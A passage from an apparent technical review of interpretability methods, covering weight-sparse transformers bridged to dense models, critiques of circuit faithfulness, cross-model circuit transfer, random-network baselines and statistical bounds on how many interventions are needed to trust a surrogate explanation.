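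This shows that small changes in a circuit's surroundings can change which circuit looks better. It is weaker evidence that the network's own activations favour the better circuit, because a high success rate is easy to reach with 50 attempts per pair. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of reversing a ranking on both sets, 99.5% of pairs would show at least one reversal. It would help to know how often the same search reverses rankings that were already correct.

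An activation restored from the intact network may carry information that the circuit could not have computed, such as part of the answer, so the more activations a researcher restores, the less she learns about the circuit on its own. Geng and colleagues don't propose restored activations as a new way to score circuits.

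## Sparse models trained to be linked to a dense network

Circuits in ordinary networks are hard to read partly because each neuron connects to almost every number in the residual stream. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained new transformers with nearly all the weights at zero, and found circuits in them that a person can follow. But these circuits may not describe an ordinary, dense model, which has different weights and may do the same task in another way.

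### Training with most weights at zero

After every training step, Gao and colleagues kept only the weights with the largest magnitudes in each matrix and set the rest to zero. For example, if a matrix with weights 0.9, −0.05, 0.3 and −1.2 could keep two, its weights would become 0.9, 0, 0 and −1.2. The researchers gradually reduced the share of nonzero weights, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models.

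The models were trained on Python code. For each of 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right closing bracket, the researchers searched for the smallest circuit that gave the right token a probability of about 86% when they mean-ablated the rest of the model. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code equally well.

One circuit closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. An early MLP has one neuron that activates on both kinds of mark and another that is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the string. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections.

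Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give only 0.05, less than the 0.1 for one bracket among 10. A model using this circuit should therefore mistake long nested lists for flat ones. The complete sparse model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability.

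That prediction about dense models was correct, but it covered only their outputs. A dense model might fail on long lists for some other reason. Gao and colleagues also found that sparse and dense models have trouble with largely the same tokens, about as consistently as two dense models trained from different random starts, but this too shows agreement only in outputs.

Developers also can't simply replace dense models with sparse ones. A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as a dense model of the same ability, and the researchers consider it unlikely that sparse models will ever match frontier models. They therefore also tried to link a sparse model to an existing dense one.

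### How bridges translate activations

The link consists of learned maps called bridges, placed before each attention layer and each MLP. At each point i, an encoder E maps the dense model's residual activations d_i to the sparse model's activations s_i, and a decoder D maps in the other direction. The decoder is linear, and so is the encoder, except that it keeps only the largest values. Together the bridges serve as an alignment map. The researchers train the sparse model together with the bridges, so the surrogate itself adapts to the dense network.

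In addition to the usual penalty for predicting the next token badly, training uses three losses:

- The translation loss measures how far E(d_i) is from s_i, and D(s_i) from d_i.
- The dense-to-sparse loss comes from a hybrid run. The dense model computes up to point i, the encoder translates its activations, and the sparse model finishes. The loss is the difference between the resulting token probabilities and those of the dense model alone.
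- The sparse-to-dense loss does the same with the sparse model first and the dense model second.

A four-layer transformer has four attention layers and four MLPs. Each can come from either the sparse or the dense model, so there are 2^8, or 256, possible combinations. Training covers only the combinations that switch models once.

Every hybrid run also translates the complete set of activations for one unaltered input. The losses therefore reward agreement between the outputs of the hybrids and the dense model, but they never measure the effect of changing a single channel. By contrast, the interchange intervention training of Geiger and colleagues trains directly on swapped activations. Translating a change to one channel is therefore a real test, because the models were not trained on such changes.

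### Two changes translated into the dense model

To design a change, Gao and colleagues chose a channel by hand that mattered in a sparse circuit and seemed to encode a feature of interest. They measured its activation c on the prompt under study and c′ on a contrasting prompt. At each token, they then added

α × (c′ − c) × w

to the dense model's activations. Here w is the channel's row in the bridge, adjusted for the different scales of the two models, and α sets the strength from 0 (no change) to 1. Suppose that c is 2, c′ is −2 and w is (0.5, −0.25). At full strength, the dense activations change by (−2, 1).

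Both experiments used the same four-layer dense model, each with its own four-layer sparse model. In the first, the researchers took a channel, at the input to the last attention layer, that distinguishes single from double quotation marks. They gave the dense model a string that began with a double mark. When they added the translated change towards a single mark, the probability that the model would close the string with a single mark rose steeply.

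The second task was to put a colon after "while True" and a new line after "return True". A channel at the input to the last MLP was strongly negative on lines beginning with "if", "while" or "except", which should end in a colon. On a prompt ending in "return True", the translated change raised the probability of a colon, though less steeply than in the first experiment. The researchers call the results preliminary. They describe the first as consistent with editing the dense model's representation of the quotation mark, and the second as consistent with a partial edit.

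Both interventions act directly on the dense network. They show that adding these vectors has the predicted kind of effect on these prompts, which would be true even if the sparse model worked quite differently. They do not show whether the dense model uses the same directions when nobody intervenes.

An intervention can produce the expected output without reproducing the dense model's ordinary computation. Suppose that a dense model's output is d1 + 5 × d2. On ordinary prompts, d1 is 1 for a double quotation mark and −1 for a single one, while d2 is always 0. The sparse channel c is also 1 or −1, and an imperfect bridge translates it into d1 = 0.5c and d2 = 0.1c. The hybrid's output is then 0.5c + 0.5c = c, which is correct, so the sparse-to-dense loss is zero. Changing c from 1 to −1 adds −1 to d1 and −0.2 to d2. The dense model's output falls from 1 to −1, the value for a single mark,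 but half of this fall comes through d2, which carries no information about quotation marks on ordinary prompts.

The translation loss discourages such errors but does not rule them out. One can check for them by comparing the translated change with the actual difference between the dense model's activations on the two prompts. In the example, the actual difference is (−2, 0) and the translated change is (−1, −0.2).

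Even a perfect translation of this channel would carry over only one step of the sparse circuit. The circuit also implies that a separate signal helps attention find the opening mark. To transfer that claim, a researcher would also have to translate a change to that signal and check whether the dense model's attention moves away from the mark.

### Readable circuits that may be unfaithful

Using a sparse circuit to draw conclusions about the dense model also assumes that the circuit describes the complete sparse model. Jacob Drori questions this assumption in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*. He trained two-layer sparse models on simple stories and largely reproduced the finding that their circuits are smaller than those of a dense model. But he also found four signs that the circuit search can produce misleading circuits.

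The clearest example is a nonsense task. In the real pronoun task, a prompt such as "when leo ran to the beach," is followed by "he". Drori instead searched for a circuit that predicts "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, and found one with about 30 nodes that achieved over 95% accuracy. The real task needed only about 10 nodes, which he finds somewhat reassuring. But if the search can find a circuit for a nonsense task, it can presumably also produce a misleading circuit for a real ability.

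In a circuit for the real task, attention was spread evenly over all the words, whereas the complete model's attention head attended mainly to the name. The circuit could work without this focus on the name because it had kept only nodes that were nearly inactive on other words.

Some nodes also played different roles in the circuit and the complete model. In a circuit for sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", one node's activation at the end of the sentence depended on the gender of the first name, and the node adjusted the score of "him" accordingly. In the complete model, its activation there did not depend on the first name. In a milder example, also from Drori, a node was negative on female names in the circuit and positive on male names in the complete model, so it was higher for male names in both.

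The remaining test is the most relevant to transfer. The search used only sentences in which the two people had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. The complete model got 81% of same-gender sentences right, so it can't have relied on the opposite of the second name. Drori ran the search 100 times and kept the 77 circuits that did the original task well. Many of them gave almost no probability to the right pronoun in same-gender sentences. As with the AND surrogate tested only on (0,0) and (1,1), the search used only inputs on which two different rules give the same answer.

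Part of the problem comes from normalisation, which rescales activations to a standard size. If the complete model's activations have a size of 20, of which 10 favours the right answer, then a circuit with a size of 2, of which 1 favours the right answer, favours it just as strongly after rescaling. When Drori fixed the scaling factors at the complete model's values, the circuits became much larger. They generalised better to same-gender sentences in one model but worse in another, so fixing the scaling factors alone does not solve the problem.

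Drori concludes that the search is flawed, but not that sparse training is a mistake. His results don't fully apply to the original circuits, because he used zero ablation, which produced smaller circuits. He later thought that mean ablation might have been more faithful, though it would have required about 100 nodes for the pronoun task. Gao and colleagues also had some evidence from their complete models. Deleting a circuit's nodes badly damaged performance on its task, and the prediction about long lists came true. The criticism applies less to the two experiments on the dense model, because they used the circuit only to choose which channel to change.

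There seems to have been no formal reply. One commenter, who refers to "our experiments" and may belong to the original team, had generally found that mean ablation gives smaller circuits than zero ablation. They also called the evidence of changed roles very crisp.

Another commenter on Drori's post attributed the problem to ablating every excluded node at once. Suppose two excluded nodes add 4 and −4 to the output. Ablating both changes nothing, so the circuit passes, although each node matters. If a random half of the excluded nodes stays active instead, the test will often remove only one of the pair, and the output will shift by 4. The commenter suggested this random (stochastic) ablation, or an adversary that searches for the subset whose removal does the most damage. The adversary has to use one subset for a whole batch of prompts, or it could break even a faithful circuit by exploiting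 noise in particular inputs. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* describes a method that splits a small language model's weights into simpler parts, using an adversary during training.

### Splitting the dense model's own weights

A sparse description of a dense model can come from the model's own weights, without a second model. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) approximate a weight matrix W by the product of two sparse matrices, A and B. Each unit between A and B connects a few inputs to a few outputs. On several models, including one with 27 billion parameters, their circuits needed fewer connections than transcoder circuits to reproduce the original model equally well.

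This approach doesn't need a bridge, because raising unit i by δ adds δ times row i of B to the layer's output, and a researcher can add the same vector to the original layer's output. But a matrix can be split in many ways, each with its own units, so a unit's existence is not evidence that the network uses it as a variable. Yan and colleagues also score each circuit against the approximated model before pruning, so a claim about the original still needs to be tested on the original model itself.

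### Carrying circuits from a small model to a larger one

Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, link two dense models of different sizes. They try to predict which attention heads and MLPs matter for a task in the larger model from those that matter in the smaller one. Their map translates importance scores, whereas a bridge translates activations. A head that finds a name and a head that copies it may have the same score, so the map can predict which components matter for a task but not what each one does.

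The scores of the smaller model's components form a list s, and a learned matrix M turns it into scores sM for the larger model. A further step converts each score into a number m between 0 and 1. The researchers then run the larger model on a corrupted prompt and set each component's activation to

m × clean + (1 − m) × corrupted,

where "clean" is its value on the original prompt. Training adjusts M so that the output matches the clean one while the m's stay small on average. It therefore requires many interventions on the larger model, and saves work only if the same M serves for several tasks.

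To test this, Shao and colleagues trained M on all but one of six tasks, which included arithmetic and multiple-choice questions, and predicted the components for the task left out. They kept progressively larger shares of the top-ranked components in the larger model and averaged faithfulness over all the shares. For comparison, they computed importance scores directly in the larger model. The table gives averages over the tasks for the scoring method they consider strongest.

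| Models (billions of parameters) | Untrained random map | Learned map | Direct scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, 1 to 3 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| Llama-3, 1 to 8 | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.73 |
| Llama-3, 3 to 8 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.73 |
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.82 |
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5 to 3 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.87 |
| Qwen-2.5, 1.5 to 3 | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.87 |

The first row is less impressive than it looks because direct scoring was a weak baseline on three of the six tasks. Its scores there for the 3-billion model were only 0.25 to 0.28, hardly better than the random map's. Where direct scoring worked well, the learned map scored far below it, and on Qwen-2.5 the learned map barely improved on chance. From GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium, the learned map averaged 0.21, less than the random map.

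The successes on Llama-3 seem to depend on the smaller model's circuit. For addition, the learned map scored 0.51 on the 3-billion-parameter model. Shuffling the smaller model's scores lowered this to 0.34, and shuffling the map's targets lowered it to 0.25. On the easier of two sets of science questions, however, shuffling the smaller model's scores only lowered the result from 0.47 to 0.40, so much of that result came from the map alone.

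Shao and colleagues also tried a non-linear map between the Llama-3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. The average rose from 0.38 to 0.50 on the tasks used to train the map, but fell from 0.44 to 0.32 on tasks left out of training. Similarly, Sutter and colleagues' non-linear map for an untrained model failed on new names.

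## How much testing a conclusion about the network needs

Suppose a surrogate implies that suppressing a language model's features for the final digit will change its answer to any sum of two two-digit numbers. A researcher can check one sum, such as 36+59, with a single run of the model. But there are 8,100 such sums, and she may want the claim to cover other wordings and strengths of suppression. She can test only a sample of these cases, so she has to decide which cases the claim covers before working out how many tests it needs.

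### Explanations as answers to a set of queries

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) sets out a framework that makes this choice explicit. It treats an explanation as a surrogate that answers causal questions, or queries, about a network. One query might be what the network would output on a certain prompt with a certain activation set to 0. To use the framework, a researcher specifies

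- a distribution μ over queries, which determines how much each kind of query counts,
- a set of candidate explanations, such as all circuits up to a certain size, and
- a measure of error D, which compares two answers.

Let q(N) be the network's actual answer to query q, and S_e(q) the answer that explanation e gives. The error of e is then

L(e) = E[D(q(N), S_e(q))],

where E is the average over queries drawn from μ. The best explanation is the candidate with the lowest error. Interchange intervention accuracy, for example, is 1 − L(e) when μ gives all interchange interventions equal weight and D is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch.

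The paper's example is a network that copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, into both A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. A circuit can keep A, B or both, with any excluded part set to 0. If the queries cover only ordinary runs, all three circuits have an error of 0. If A is set to 1, the network outputs 1 for every input, but the circuit that keeps only B still outputs X. Suppose X is 0 half the time, and the queries are split equally among ordinary runs, runs with A set to 1 and runs with B set to 1. Each circuit that keeps only one part then has an error of 1/6, and the circuit that keeps both has an error of 0.

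If some explanation has no error, adding queries can only reduce the number of other explanations that also have none. Choosing the smallest circuit is no substitute for adding queries, because with ordinary runs alone it would leave A and B tied and rule out the only correct circuit, which contains both.

Nothing in the framework prevents a researcher from choosing queries that favour her explanation. The paper permits this as long as she reports her choice, so that readers can treat it as an assumption.

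### Random networks as a baseline

The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain where the signal predicted the photographs' emotional content, because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance matches.

The equivalent check for a network is to apply the same method to a copy with random weights, which has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites earlier studies in which several methods failed this check. Heatmaps meant to show which pixels influenced an image classifier's output still looked plausible after its weights were randomised, and sparse autoencoders found features that seemed meaningful in untrained transformers.

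The paper's own experiments cover only probes, which are simple models trained to read some property off a network's activations. In one experiment, probes used the activations of BERT, an older language model, to predict whether a film review was positive. Probes on the trained model did much better than guessing at every layer, but they didn't do significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. When the task was to identify parts of speech, probes on the trained model did better than those on the random copies only at the middle layers.

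A third experiment used a Pythia model with 160 million parameters to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The model's token embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, and the trained model's last layers did clearly better than that.

These results don't show that trained layers lack the information. A random network passes on much of its input, so a probe can still pick up words such as "awful". Comparing a trained network with random networks measures what training added, which a comparison with guessing does not. Probes also give evidence only of association. The closest result for interventions comes from Sutter and colleagues, whose non-linear maps reached perfect accuracy on untrained language models.

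The comparison doesn't require many random networks. With B of them, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1).

If the trained network beats all 20 random networks, the p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, which is just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

A surrogate's failure in this comparison is evidence against the claim that it describes something the trained network learned. The failure doesn't invalidate any correct predictions the surrogate made about the network's responses.

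### What a run of agreements shows

Suppose a surrogate and the network give different results on a share p of interventions. If a researcher draws n interventions independently, the probability that the results match on all of them is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the mismatch rate is the largest p for which this probability is at least 5%. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 matches the bound is about 1%, and after 3,000 it is about 0.1%. One mismatch among 300 tests raises the bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

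If the surrogate often disagrees, the researcher will want to estimate how often. Asiaee gives a formula for planning this, based on Hoeffding's inequality. To get within ε of the true rate with probability 1 − δ, she needs

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

With ε and δ both at 0.05, this is 3.689/0.005, or 738 tests. Getting within 0.01 takes 18,445. The formula does not include the size of the network, so 738 tests are enough whether the network has four neurons or billions of parameters.

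Both results hold only for the distribution she drew the interventions from. For the network that copies X into A and B, suppose 1% of the tests set A to 1 and the rest are ordinary runs. The circuit that keeps only B is wrong on 0.5% of these tests, so it has a 22% chance of passing 300 in a row. If it passes, the researcher will conclude, correctly, that it disagrees with the network on less than 1% of tests drawn this way. But if she uses the circuit to predict what happens whenever A is set to 1, it will be wrong half the time.

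A bound on the disagreement rate carries over to a new distribution if that distribution is similar enough to the one tested. If no case is more than k times as common in the new distribution as in the tests, the disagreement rate can be at most k times as high. In the example, setting A to 1 goes from 1% of cases to all of them, so k is 100 and a bound of 1% becomes 100%, which rules nothing out. No such k exists for an intervention that the tests never included.

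The tests also have to be independent. Suppose the 300 interventions come from 30 prompts, ten on each, and the ten on any one prompt either all succeed or all fail. She then has only 30 independent results, and the bound is 9.5%.

Testing many surrogates makes it more likely that an inaccurate one will pass by chance. A circuit that disagrees with the network on 2% of interventions has only a 0.2% chance of passing 300 tests. But if a researcher tests 100 such circuits, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 21%. She can correct for this by dividing the permitted 5% risk of error by 100, which raises the number of agreements needed to bound the disagreement rate at 1% from 299 to 757. She can also pick a circuit with one set of tests and then check it on a new set.

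### Choosing tests along the way

These calculations assume that the researcher fixes the number of tests in advance. Asiaee points out that interpretability researchers often watch the results as they arrive, stop when the evidence looks good enough, and look for interventions that might fail.

Stopping as soon as a long run of agreements appears can make a poor surrogate look good. A surrogate that disagrees with the network on 10% of interventions has less than a 5% chance of passing all of the first 29 tests. But a researcher who restarts the count after every disagreement will eventually see 29 agreements in a row, after about 200 tests on average.

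Asiaee's method, certified interventional fidelity, replaces the single interval at the end with a new interval after every test. The intervals are wide enough that, with 95% probability, every one of them contains the true rate, so the researcher can stop whenever she likes. The simplest version divides the permitted 5% risk of error among all possible stopping points and gives the nth test a share proportional to 1/n². With this version, getting within 0.05 of the true rate takes 4,172 tests instead of 738.

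A second version works like a series of bets. For each possible disagreement rate m, an imaginary gambler starts with one coin and bets before every test that the true rate is not m. If the rate is m, the bets are fair, and the gambler's chance of ever having 20 coins is at most 1 in 20. So the researcher can rule out m as soon as the gambler has 20 coins. For m = 0.1, the largest bet the method allows multiplies the gambler's coins by 1.05 after each agreement, so 62 agreements turn one coin into more than 20. In practice the method needed 64, because it starts with smaller bets. If the researcher had fixed the number of tests beforehand, 29 agreements would have been enough.

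The method also lets her concentrate on interventions that she expects to fail. She draws a share α of her tests from a distribution of her choice and the rest from the original distribution. She then weights each result by the intervention's probability under the original distribution divided by its probability under the mixture. Suppose that 2% of the original interventions always fail, the rest never do, and she draws 30% of her tests only from the failing kind. Failures then make up 31.4% of her results. Each has a weight of 0.02/0.314, or about 0.064, so the weighted failure rate is 2%, the same as in the original distribution.

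Asiaee tried this on a network that recognises handwritten digits. The surrogates in the table keep 256 of the 512 units in the network's second hidden layer. In each test, every kept unit had a fixed chance of taking its value from another image, in both the surrogate and the network. The two agreed if they then gave the same digit. The last two columns give the number of tests needed to establish at least 90% agreement when that chance was 10%.

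| How the surrogate was made | Agreement, 10% chance | Agreement, 50% chance | Tests, betting | Tests, simple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the units that vary most | 0.990 | 0.689 | 64 | 1,141 |
| Merging units | 0.984 | 0.559 | 93 | 1,219 |
| Keeping random units | 0.954 | 0.521 | 249 | 3,549 |

Betting greatly reduces the number of tests, but the drop in agreement between the second and third columns matters more for transfer. A researcher could establish with 64 tests that the first surrogate agrees with the network at least 90% of the time, and the surrogate would still be wrong on nearly a third of interventions that swap more units.

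The evidence for steering tests towards failures is weak. Asiaee compared random sampling with a sampler that learned from earlier failures, using five runs of each. To show that a poor surrogate agreed less than 70% of the time, random sampling needed a median of 88 tests and the learning sampler 118. To show that a good surrogate agreed at least 90% of the time, random sampling needed a median of 1,217 tests and the learning sampler 3,800. The poor surrogate failed on almost half of all interventions, so random tests found failures easily. Steering should help more when failures are rare and alike, but these experiments didn't include such a case.

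### Inputs unlike the tested ones

A surrogate can pass a very large test on familiar inputs and still fail on new ones. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer transformers on strings of brackets of 20 types, nested up to 10 levels deep. The models had to choose the right closing bracket when its partner was at least ten positions back. They did this mainly with attention in the second layer, which compares a list of numbers at the current position with a list at each earlier one. The researchers made surrogates by keeping only the few directions in which these lists varied most over 1,000 training strings.

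With just four directions, the surrogate almost always made the same prediction as the original on strings whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had occurred in training. On strings with new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the surrogate differed from it considerably. Each kind of test used 20,000 strings, which by Hoeffding's inequality is enough to estimate an average score per string to within 0.01. The good result on familiar patterns was therefore not due to chance, and testing more strings with those patterns would not have revealed the differences on new ones.

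Another surrogate gave all its attention to the highest-scoring bracket. It matched the original well on new patterns, but not on strings with deeper nesting than any in training. On those strings, the original was right about 75% of the time, and the surrogate did slightly better. So passing one test on unfamiliar inputs didn't guarantee passing another. Researchers also can't correct for this mismatch by assuming that surrogates always generalise worse than the original networks.

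Friedman and colleagues found that surrogates with few directions kept coarse features, such as whether the nesting depth was odd or even. Those features may be enough for easier strings. But a feature that varies little in the training strings can disappear from the surrogate even if the network needs it for new strings.

They found a similar gap in four-layer models trained on Java code. When they simplified one attention head at a time, the surrogates agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was largest for names that had appeared earlier in the code. When they simplified one head that seems to copy such names, agreement was 75% on Java and as low as 61% on one of the other languages. But they found no clear gap on Java code with deeper nesting. They suggest this is because code written by people contains other clues to the correct bracket.

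These models are tiny compared with current ones, and the researchers simplified only one component at a time. Later work has found related failures. Joshi and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kantamneni and colleagues in which probes built on sparse autoencoder features failed on data unlike their training data. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites 2025 work by Victoria Li and colleagues as evidence that circuits often fail to generalise. The pronoun circuits that Drori found in sparse models also failed to generalise to sentences in which both people had the same gender.

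Each kind of new input therefore needs its own test. If a researcher can't obtain the new inputs yet, she needs a reason to think that what the surrogate leaves out won't matter for them. For the bracket models, she could write a few deeply nested strings and measure how much the lists vary outside the four directions. Large variation would be a warning, but small variation would not prove the surrogate safe, since the network may depend on small differences.

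### What would have happened on one prompt

A claim about a single prompt is the narrowest kind, yet Joshi and colleagues hold that it needs the strongest evidence. In one of their examples, a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". The question is what it would have answered if its activations at layer 5 had been those it has for "The Colosseum is in". Following Pearl, they describe three steps:

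1. Use the observed run to infer the background factors that led to "Paris".
2. Change the activations at layer 5.
3. Work out the new answer with the background factors unchanged.

They argue that activation patching performs only the second step, because it lacks the structural model that the first and third require. They conclude that most counterfactual claims about networks rest on evidence about interventions in general.

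The first step is difficult in medicine because hidden factors affect each patient, but a deterministic network has no hidden factors. The researcher already has the input, and the network's code and weights are the structural model. She can therefore carry out all three steps by running the Eiffel Tower prompt once more with layer 5 overwritten, and she needs no statistics.

Joshi and colleagues say it is an open question when patching and counterfactuals coincide in transformers. For the scores on a known prompt, they seem to coincide whenever the researcher has specified exactly what to overwrite and what to hold fixed. Joshi and colleagues rightly insist that what is held fixed matters. After the same overwrite, the model might still answer "Paris" if attention is frozen at its original values, but "Rome" if attention can change. These are answers to two different questions, and the researcher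 can settle each by running the model once. For sampled text, she must also hold the random draws fixed.

An average over prompts can limit the number of exceptions, although, as the paper warns, it doesn't show what happens in any single case. In another of Asiaee's experiments, restoring 13 attention heads of GPT-2 small recovered an average of 97.2% of its behaviour in the task of naming a recipient. At most 5.6% of the prompts could have shown a recovery of half or less, because a larger share would have brought the average below 97.2%.

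A researcher needs only one more run to show that a particular head was necessary for the answer on one prompt under a particular kind of ablation. Ruling out every other head or group of heads takes far more runs, because GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three.

A rerun also can't show by itself what the model would have answered if it had believed the Eiffel Tower was in Rome. The researcher needs an alignment map that correctly identifies the activations that make up the belief, and she can't confirm the map with a single run on one prompt.
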